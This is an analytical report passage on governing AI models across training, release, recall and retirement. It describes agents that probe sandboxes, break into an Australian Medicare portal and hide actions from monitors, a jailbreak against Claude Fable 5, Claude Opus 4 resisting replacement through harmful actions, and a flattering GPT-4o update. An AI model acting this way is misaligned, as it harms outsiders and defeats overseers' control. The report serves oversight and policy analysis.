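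Suppose a developer claims that the agents in a training run can't harm outsiders. It might divide this into smaller claims, such as that the agents can't reach the internet and that staff would notice if they tried, and give evidence for each. A reviewer could challenge any part of the argument. After OpenAI's incident on 20 September, the claim about the internet would have failed, and the developer would have had to show how it had repaired the network before relying on that claim again. An ordinary checklist, by contrast, might record only that a sandbox was in place.

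OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers would clean the training data so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. They would also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and stop if the rate reaches a limit set in advance. Automatic graders would see a model's answers but not its written reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that earns a better score, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of warning.

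Developers would test containment by having versions of the model from the training run search for ways out of the sandbox. They would also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. An alert would automatically pause a run before it could do harm. Automatic pausing would remove much of the delay in OpenAI's August system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI added a list of measures for one stage of training, drawn from its own failures. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as they are in aviation, because new abilities appear unpredictably at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a part will fail, which nobody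 can yet do for a model that is still in training. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases into its own process, though for now these are one company's promises, and it can change them.

### What the law requires before release

The legal duties are weaker than OpenAI's proposal in some respects, but a company can't drop them when they become inconvenient. Five sets of rules matter most for developers in Europe and the United States.

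| Rules | Main duties before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks and secure the models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Assess risks during development, continue only if they are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
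| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and inform the state about risks from internal use | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety and transparency duties similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | Audits start in 2028 |

The EU code comes closest to a system of checkpoints. Its signatories set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept and commit to evaluating a model at chosen points during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not continue development, release or use until they have reduced it. Signatories first judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office receives their reasoning and can question it. A developer that doesn't sign must still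 meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that it does.

California pays more attention to internal use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The law also covers the security of unreleased weights, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. If a developer publishes a weak framework and follows it, the state has little power to demand a better one.

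These laws have already affected how companies describe their practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its work meets the Californian law and the EU code. The framework applies to released models and, only "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. That would probably include an agent that hides its actions from monitors, but it is less clear that it would include one that leaks private data by mistake while its monitors work normally. OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond the law, so much of what it does before release remains voluntary.

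### What evaluations miss

Checkpoints depend on tests that reveal a model's problems. Some problems appear only when a model works for a long time, so shorter tests can miss them even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI used a model designed for long tasks internally, it found failures that the evaluations before deployment had missed. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored some of that access.

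The tests change quickly. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September, less than three weeks after releasing the model, and added the model's results on the new versions. The company was right to publish these, but a model that passes a test might fail a better version a month later.

Developers can partly compensate by being more cautious when they are in doubt. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Its framework also allows it to assume a cautious upper limit on the abilities of models that might deliberately underperform. Outside evaluators can also help because they use different methods and have less stake in the result. These measures wouldn't reliably expose failures that appear only after weeks of real work. To find those, a developer probably has to give the model more access in small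 steps while people can still stop it, so internal deployment is a kind of test as well as a source of risk.

### Who checks the developer

Even with a perfect test, the decision to release a model rests with a company that has spent heavily on it and wants to sell it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that the problem lies deeper than specific rules, in the companies' culture. His criticism carries weight because he knew how OpenAI described its risks to the public, but it is still one insider's judgement. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, which suggests that its internal warnings sometimes work.

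One remedy is to let outsiders examine the company from within. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI had built the system and knew it far better, yet two visitors found these flaws in three weeks, which is strong evidence that outside review catches problems that internal checks miss.

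The pilot also had limits. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Companies legitimately worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. A regulator could address this concern by receiving the full report in confidence, so that at least one body outside the company knew what the evaluators had found.

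Audits are more formal. An auditor compares what a company did with what it had promised or what the law requires, and can do this without designing new tests. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but Illinois's law would require audits. A yearly audit is slow for an industry in which OpenAI cancelled the successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra. An audit couldn't have stopped the July attack while it was happening, but an auditor could have found beforehand that OpenAI wasn't monitoring all the training runs in which its models used tools.

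## Governance after release: monitoring, incident reports and recall

An AI model can pass every test before release and still do harm that its developer didn't foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The user hadn't explicitly approved any of this. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never used the assistant, and a test that checked only whether the assistant could book a class would have counted the result as a success.

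### Why a model's risks change after release

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers prepare in advance to restrict models they have already released, a subject on which very little public work existed at the time. They argued that testers will miss some risks because a general-purpose model has too many uses to try, and because some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers. Other risks arise after testing, as users connect the model to new tools, write better prompts or build software that lets it plan and act in a loop. The developer may also install small updates without repeating the full tests.

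In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour without changing the model's weights. Programs that let the model work on its own, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, now run properly. Start-ups sell them to the public, and journalists discover that a group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the culprits and tighten its controls before it can raise the limit again.

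Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if the developer offers it as a service, since a customer may strengthen an ability that the testers found harmless. Attackers also keep looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use that model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. So the safety of a released model depends partly on which other models exist, and no developer can test for that in advance.

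### From staged release to monitoring

A developer can limit the damage from unexpected problems by releasing a model in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. If a problem appears while only a few partners have access, it harms fewer people and the company can still change its plans. But trusted partners rarely try what a criminal would, so a first stage without incidents is only weak evidence that a wider release will be safe.

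Once the public has access to a model, the developer has to monitor how people use it. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who barely gets past the classifier will usually still get only harmless material. This safety margin also means that the model refuses some reasonable requests from ordinary programmers.

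A classifier can still miss an attacker who splits a job into many innocent-looking pieces. To find such patterns, a company needs records that cover a longer period. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, even though this made the model less attractive to some customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that analysts may have more data than they can make sense of, and that skilled attackers or the models themselves may learn to evade monitoring. They recommend giving one team clear responsibility for monitoring, like the security operations centres that watch many companies' networks around the clock.

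The company must also decide beforehand which findings will make it test the model again or restrict it. *Deployment corrections* includes these triggers in its preparations, along with a written response plan and a substitute for customers who can't do without the service. Some triggers should work automatically because a failure may spread before managers can meet to respond. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) combines thresholds with continuous logging, which the company needs to tell when the model has crossed one.

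### The range of corrections

The mildest correction is to change a filter. If a model starts writing code that looks like malware, the developer can block such answers without changing the rest of the service. Lowering the limit on requests per hour slows down someone who needs thousands of answers, such as a producer of disinformation, though it doesn't make any single answer safer. The developer can also switch off features such as web browsing or fine-tuning, or shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

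How the company can restrict users depends on what it knows about them. It can block an abuser it has identified. If it can't tell who the attackers are, it can limit access to an approved list of customers, such as energy companies, but this is safe only as long as attackers can't break into the approved accounts. The company can also forbid particular uses, such as running critical machinery, though it then has to find out what its customers are doing.

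In a rollback, the developer replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew the update three days later. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its expert testers' concerns. A rollback works well if the fault is new, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the company might also have to remove older versions if they may share the fault.

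The most drastic correction is a shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to its servers or destroying the weights. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have emergency stops too. Stopping a model can break the products that other companies have built on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate much longer over a model that hospitals or power companies were using. That is a good reason to have milder corrections ready, which companies would be less tempted to delay.

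### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, when Fable 5 had been available for three days, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

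The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check it.

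Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Mythos 5 came back earlier, on 26 June, for a set of approved US organisations. The government had used the most drastic correction short of destroying the model, although the lasting change to Fable 5 was one of the mildest. The government could have asked for the new classifier and left the model running, but the jailbreak would then have stayed available to users until the classifier was ready.

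Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

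On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and it affected only a narrow task. It might score higher on the others, because it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. A government and a company could still disagree when using a scale like this, but they would know which point they disagreed about.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. The company objected to a recall over one narrow jailbreak and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. That may be exaggerated, but Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks for every current model. A rule that allowed a recall over any jailbreak would therefore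 leave the decision to whoever chose which models to investigate.

### The EU's power to withdraw or recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while recall takes back or disables what the provider has already supplied. A developer can do both by cutting off access if the model runs on its own servers.

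The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes it as new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with actual incidents. By early December, the Commission had announced no such order.

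So far, the European Commission has asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, some of them about security and how companies monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

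Several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, including by removing models from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. The Commission's caution is defensible, because an order based on weak evidence would repeat the main fault of the Fable 5 suspension. But collecting better evidence takes time, and the Commission depends heavily on companies to tell it what went wrong.

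### Who must report, to whom and by when

Incident-reporting laws are supposed to provide that information. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
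|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary |
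| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | In effect from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
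| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines in the EU code don't cover every company. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, which has only the vaguer duty in the Act. In the United States, a company may soon have to report the same event to two states on different schedules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York can reduce the duplication by accepting federal rules as an alternative standard, if any are adopted.

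The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. A summary of New York's law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives four kinds of reportable incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test and in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

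IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the company must state whether the incident involved internal use. In Australia, OpenAI's agents broke into a government website and read some files without hurting anybody, which would probably not count as an incident.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

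Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from government emails. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September.

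Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. His reason for waiting has some merit, because a premature warning can send an agency looking for a problem that doesn't exist. But the EU code addresses this by asking for a short first report and fuller ones later.

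OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it had found. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, a five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. Even if the incident had met the legal definitions, those reports would have gone to New York, Brussels or California. A company can satisfy its own regulator without telling the foreign government whose website its agent entered. Australia also lost time because the email reached a minor inbox and the agency then rated the incident as low impact. A deadline would have helped more if each country had also named an office to receive urgent reports from AI companies.

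On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory safeguards, including breach reporting, and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). His government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no starting date. The review asks officials to consider reporting rules that cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This wording is much broader than New York's definition and would cover the Medicare breach.

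The agent's access broke no existing Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such acts. It also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. This protection makes sense when the victim may never find out on its own, because a company that feared prosecution would otherwise have a strong reason to stay silent.

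OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident. According to Fortune (2026), it did not confirm that its agents had attacked a wiki until Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A legal definition would settle what companies must report, but regulators would still need a way to notice when a company fails to report. The EU has set up a tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

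### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these corrections depend on the developer still controlling the model. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models behind an API or a similar interface, and called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order of 12 June could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic, but every copy downloaded in the previous three days would have kept working. Similarly, a provider could obey a European Commission order to withdraw an open-weight model, but no one could fully carry out an order to recall it.

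A developer that discovers a serious fault after releasing a model's weights can ask websites to delete them, and it can also publish a warning and a corrected version. A clinic or a university would probably install the corrected version because it wants a safe model. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse customers they know are misusing the old version. Potential targets can improve their defences. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which would help against agents of any origin, including those running on weights that nobody can take back.

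Before releasing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if nothing serious appears. The delay burdens people who need to run the model privately or adapt it to their own language, but it lets the developer correct the model while outsiders are first trying to break it.

Supporters of open release reply that openness makes models safer. Anyone with the weights can study how a model works internally, repeat the company's tests and look for faults that the company missed or would prefer to hide. They don't need the company's permission, and they can keep studying a version after the company stops offering it. This argument is strong for models of modest ability, where an undiscovered fault may do more harm than a malicious user could.

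The comparison with open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and everyone benefits from the repair, works less well for dangerous abilities. Someone using a model to plan an attack doesn't want the flaw repaired, as a software user normally would, and publishing it may help him. Outsiders can also find some problems without the weights, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But closer study of a closed model requires the company's consent, and the company can set conditions, as OpenAI did when it kept control over what METR and Redwood Research could publish about its monitoring system. A regulator that wanted the benefits of outside scrutiny without an irreversible release of the weights would have to guarantee that the company couldn't refuse researchers access or censor their findings.

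## Retirement: withdrawing models and keeping or deleting their weights

Developers retire most AI models because they have newer ones to offer, not because anyone has found the models dangerous. They can therefore prepare months ahead, which an emergency recall rarely allows. They have to decide how much warning to give customers, what to do with the data the system collected, and whether to keep the weights.

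A developer deprecates a model by announcing that it will end the model's service, and retires the model when it does so. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". Afterwards, the developer can delete the weights or archive them so that it could run the model again. Anthropic, for example, deprecated Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026, retired it on 5 August and has promised to archive it. Customers can't tell whether a retired model has been archived or deleted, since they can't use it either way, but the developer can restore it only if the weights were kept.

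A model can also retire from one service and stay active on another. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate, so Anthropic tells customers on those platforms to check which date applies to them.

### How much notice users get

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. ChatGPT users have often had less warning than developers. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI gave them 90 days for one old model and 30 for another.

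| Model | Service it leaves | Announcement | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
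| GPT-4o, remaining versions | OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI is due to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from its API with about half of the six months' notice it states as its minimum. A safety or compliance problem would justify the shorter notice, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives no reason. The first version of GPT-4o got the full six months, as OpenAI scheduled it in April 2026 for shutdown in October. A hospital that needs six months to test a replacement can't rely on the minimum if the developer may halve it without explanation.

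### Disconnecting the old model

The organisation that built a system on the model has most of the work to do. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of European training material on AI and personal data, recommends, as NIST's framework does, that organisations plan for decommissioning in advance, ideally when they first design the system. The organisation lists everything that feeds data into the system or uses its output. If a bank retires its fraud detector but overlooks one connection, customers could keep receiving false alarms about their credit cards.

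The organisation then tells the people affected, including its data protection officer, and moves the dependent systems to a replacement. When GPT-5.4 left Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in August 2026, OpenAI told customers to update default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because nobody may look at them for months. OpenAI recommends running typical requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. For a critical system, the organisation might run both versions side by side for a while.

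When Anthropic retires a model, API requests to it fail with an error, including those from any program that someone forgot to update. ChatGPT instead moves old conversations to a newer model. Switching automatically is more convenient, but a system's behavior can change without anyone noticing. For software that sorts patients or approves payments, an obvious failure is probably safer than an unannounced change of model.

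Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o lose their versions on the day the original leaves the API. OpenAI plans to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing self-service customers eight days earlier, on 6 January 2027. After that, those customers won't be able to fine-tune a newer OpenAI model in the same way.

Once the replacement works, the organisation should switch off the old system's interfaces and cancel the accounts, passwords and API keys it used. An agent that booked business trips, for example, may have had credentials for calendars and a company card. Unless the organisation cancels them, anyone who finds them can still use them after the agent is shut down.

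### Personal data and records

Personal data may remain in training sets, user feedback, records of requests, test environments and backups. The organisation has to find all of it and work out what the law requires it to keep, such as some financial records. It should then erase the rest, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data longer than necessary. Deleting a file often leaves backup copies. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* suggests cryptographic erasure as one solution, in which the organisation stores the data encrypted and later destroys the key, making every encrypted copy unreadable.

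The weights can also expose personal data, because a model may memorise parts of its training data and repeat someone's address when prompted. Data protection law might apply to the model itself unless the developer can show that nobody can extract personal data from the weights. The chapter therefore advises organisations that archive a model to check it thoroughly for privacy problems or to protect it like the training data, with access controls, encryption and eventual deletion.

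An organisation should keep some records after it retires a system. A final report can explain what the system did, who was responsible, and when and why the organisation retired it, and can list the last performance figures, unsolved problems and software versions. Someone may complain a year later that a bank's system wrongly rejected their loan application in its last month of use, and without these records the bank might not know which version made the decision. The organisation should also record what data it deleted, when, and on whose authority.

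### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Some people had grown attached to the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Their movement became known as #Keep4o. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to transfer work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

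In January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's second retirement. It argued that newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The share among paying subscribers was higher if OpenAI's figure included free users, for whom it hadn't restored the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but let business and education customers use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

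The protests showed that retiring a model can hurt people when it still works, but not that GPT-4o was good for its users. OpenAI had already withdrawn one flattering update to it, and The Decoder describes even the model's usual style as people-pleasing. A trait that users enjoy can therefore be a safety reason to retire a model. Those users still need time to adjust, and 15 days was short for a model that OpenAI had already had to bring back once.

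### GPT-5.5 and partial retirement

GPT-5.5 had a much shorter run, from its release on 23 April 2026 to its removal from ChatGPT and Codex in October, less than six months later. Most ChatGPT users did not have to do anything, but El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026) reports that Codex users had to change any script that called GPT-5.5 by name.

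In mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns still didn't include the main GPT-5.5 model. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, approved life-science researchers can also keep using a specialised version. OpenAI plans a similar partial retirement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December but will stay available through a separate programme, Daybreak Blue.

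If OpenAI removes a model only from the ChatGPT menu, the model still counts as in service for governance purposes. It still runs on OpenAI's servers and answers outside users' requests, so the company still has to secure it, watch for misuse and repair its safeguards. Those tasks may get less attention once the company's staff and most of its users have moved on to a newer model.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

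Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) extended the promise to keep weights, which had covered publicly released models, to models that the company uses significantly for its own work from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to store the answers with a report on the model's use. It will record any preferences the model expresses about how future models should be developed and used, but it didn't promise to act on them.

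Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model formally retired on 5 January 2026 but stayed available to paying users of Claude's website and, on request, through the API. In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace with my own retirement" and expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months, and reviewed the weekly essays before publication but didn't edit them. TuttoTech's *Ecco cosa fa Anthropic con la sua “vecchia”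 intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people subscribed, while critics dismissed the newsletter as clever marketing for a program that imitates conversation. Anthropic hasn't promised the same treatment for other models.

Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep model weights include safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, usually by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left no other way to avoid being replaced. If a model behaves this way because it treats replacement as final, a credible promise to keep its weights might remove part of the cause. This is plausible, but Anthropic cited no experiment that compared models with and without such a promise. Anthropic also relies on training models to respond more calmly to the prospect of retirement.

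That training makes the interviews hard to interpret. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, presents data in which older Claude models express strong aversion to deprecation and newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. But the newer models may equally well have learned to give calmer answers, or may never have had anything like an aversion. Anthropic warns that the answers depend on context and on whether the model trusts the company.

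### The case for keeping weights

Deleting a model can't be undone, so archiving it keeps the developer's options open. Cost is a poor reason to delete a model because storage is cheap. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Cost is a good reason to retire a model, though, because keeping it ready to answer requests is expensive. Anthropic says this expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

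Archived weights are also valuable for research. Without them, scientists can't repeat experiments on a retired model or use a test invented later to check whether its successor is safer. Outside researchers benefit only if the company lets them use the archive. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's promise to preserve weights an excellent first step but argues that companies still need practical ways to preserve access.

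The weights can also help investigators after an incident. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing records of past runs, but such records show only what an agent did on one occasion. With the weights, the same tools and a copy of the portal, investigators could repeat the task many times, see how often the model broke in and test whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. They would also need the agent's original instructions and software, so a company should archive these with the model. A company that deleted a model soon after an incident would destroy evidence that might count against it.

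The most speculative argument is that models might have interests that deletion would harm. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, and an interview can't settle the question. But if there is even a small chance that deletion does a serious and irreversible wrong, storing 140 gigabytes is a small burden for avoiding it. This precautionary argument supports keeping the file much more strongly than it supports continuing to run the model or publishing its essays.

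### The case for deleting them

Deleting a retired model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them later. A company that promises to keep weights for as long as it exists must guard a growing archive for decades, perhaps through financial trouble or a change of owner, and possibly against a foreign intelligence service. If a model is exceptionally good at attacking computers or assisting with biological weapons, one security breach could do far more damage than deleting the model and losing some future research.

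The evidence for this danger is thin, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights. An archive is also easier to protect than a working model, because the company can encrypt it and disconnect it from every network. A model becomes less valuable to a thief as it ages. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, someone who steals a three-year-old general model gains little beyond what they could download. A model built for one dangerous task might stay ahead of open-weight models for longer.

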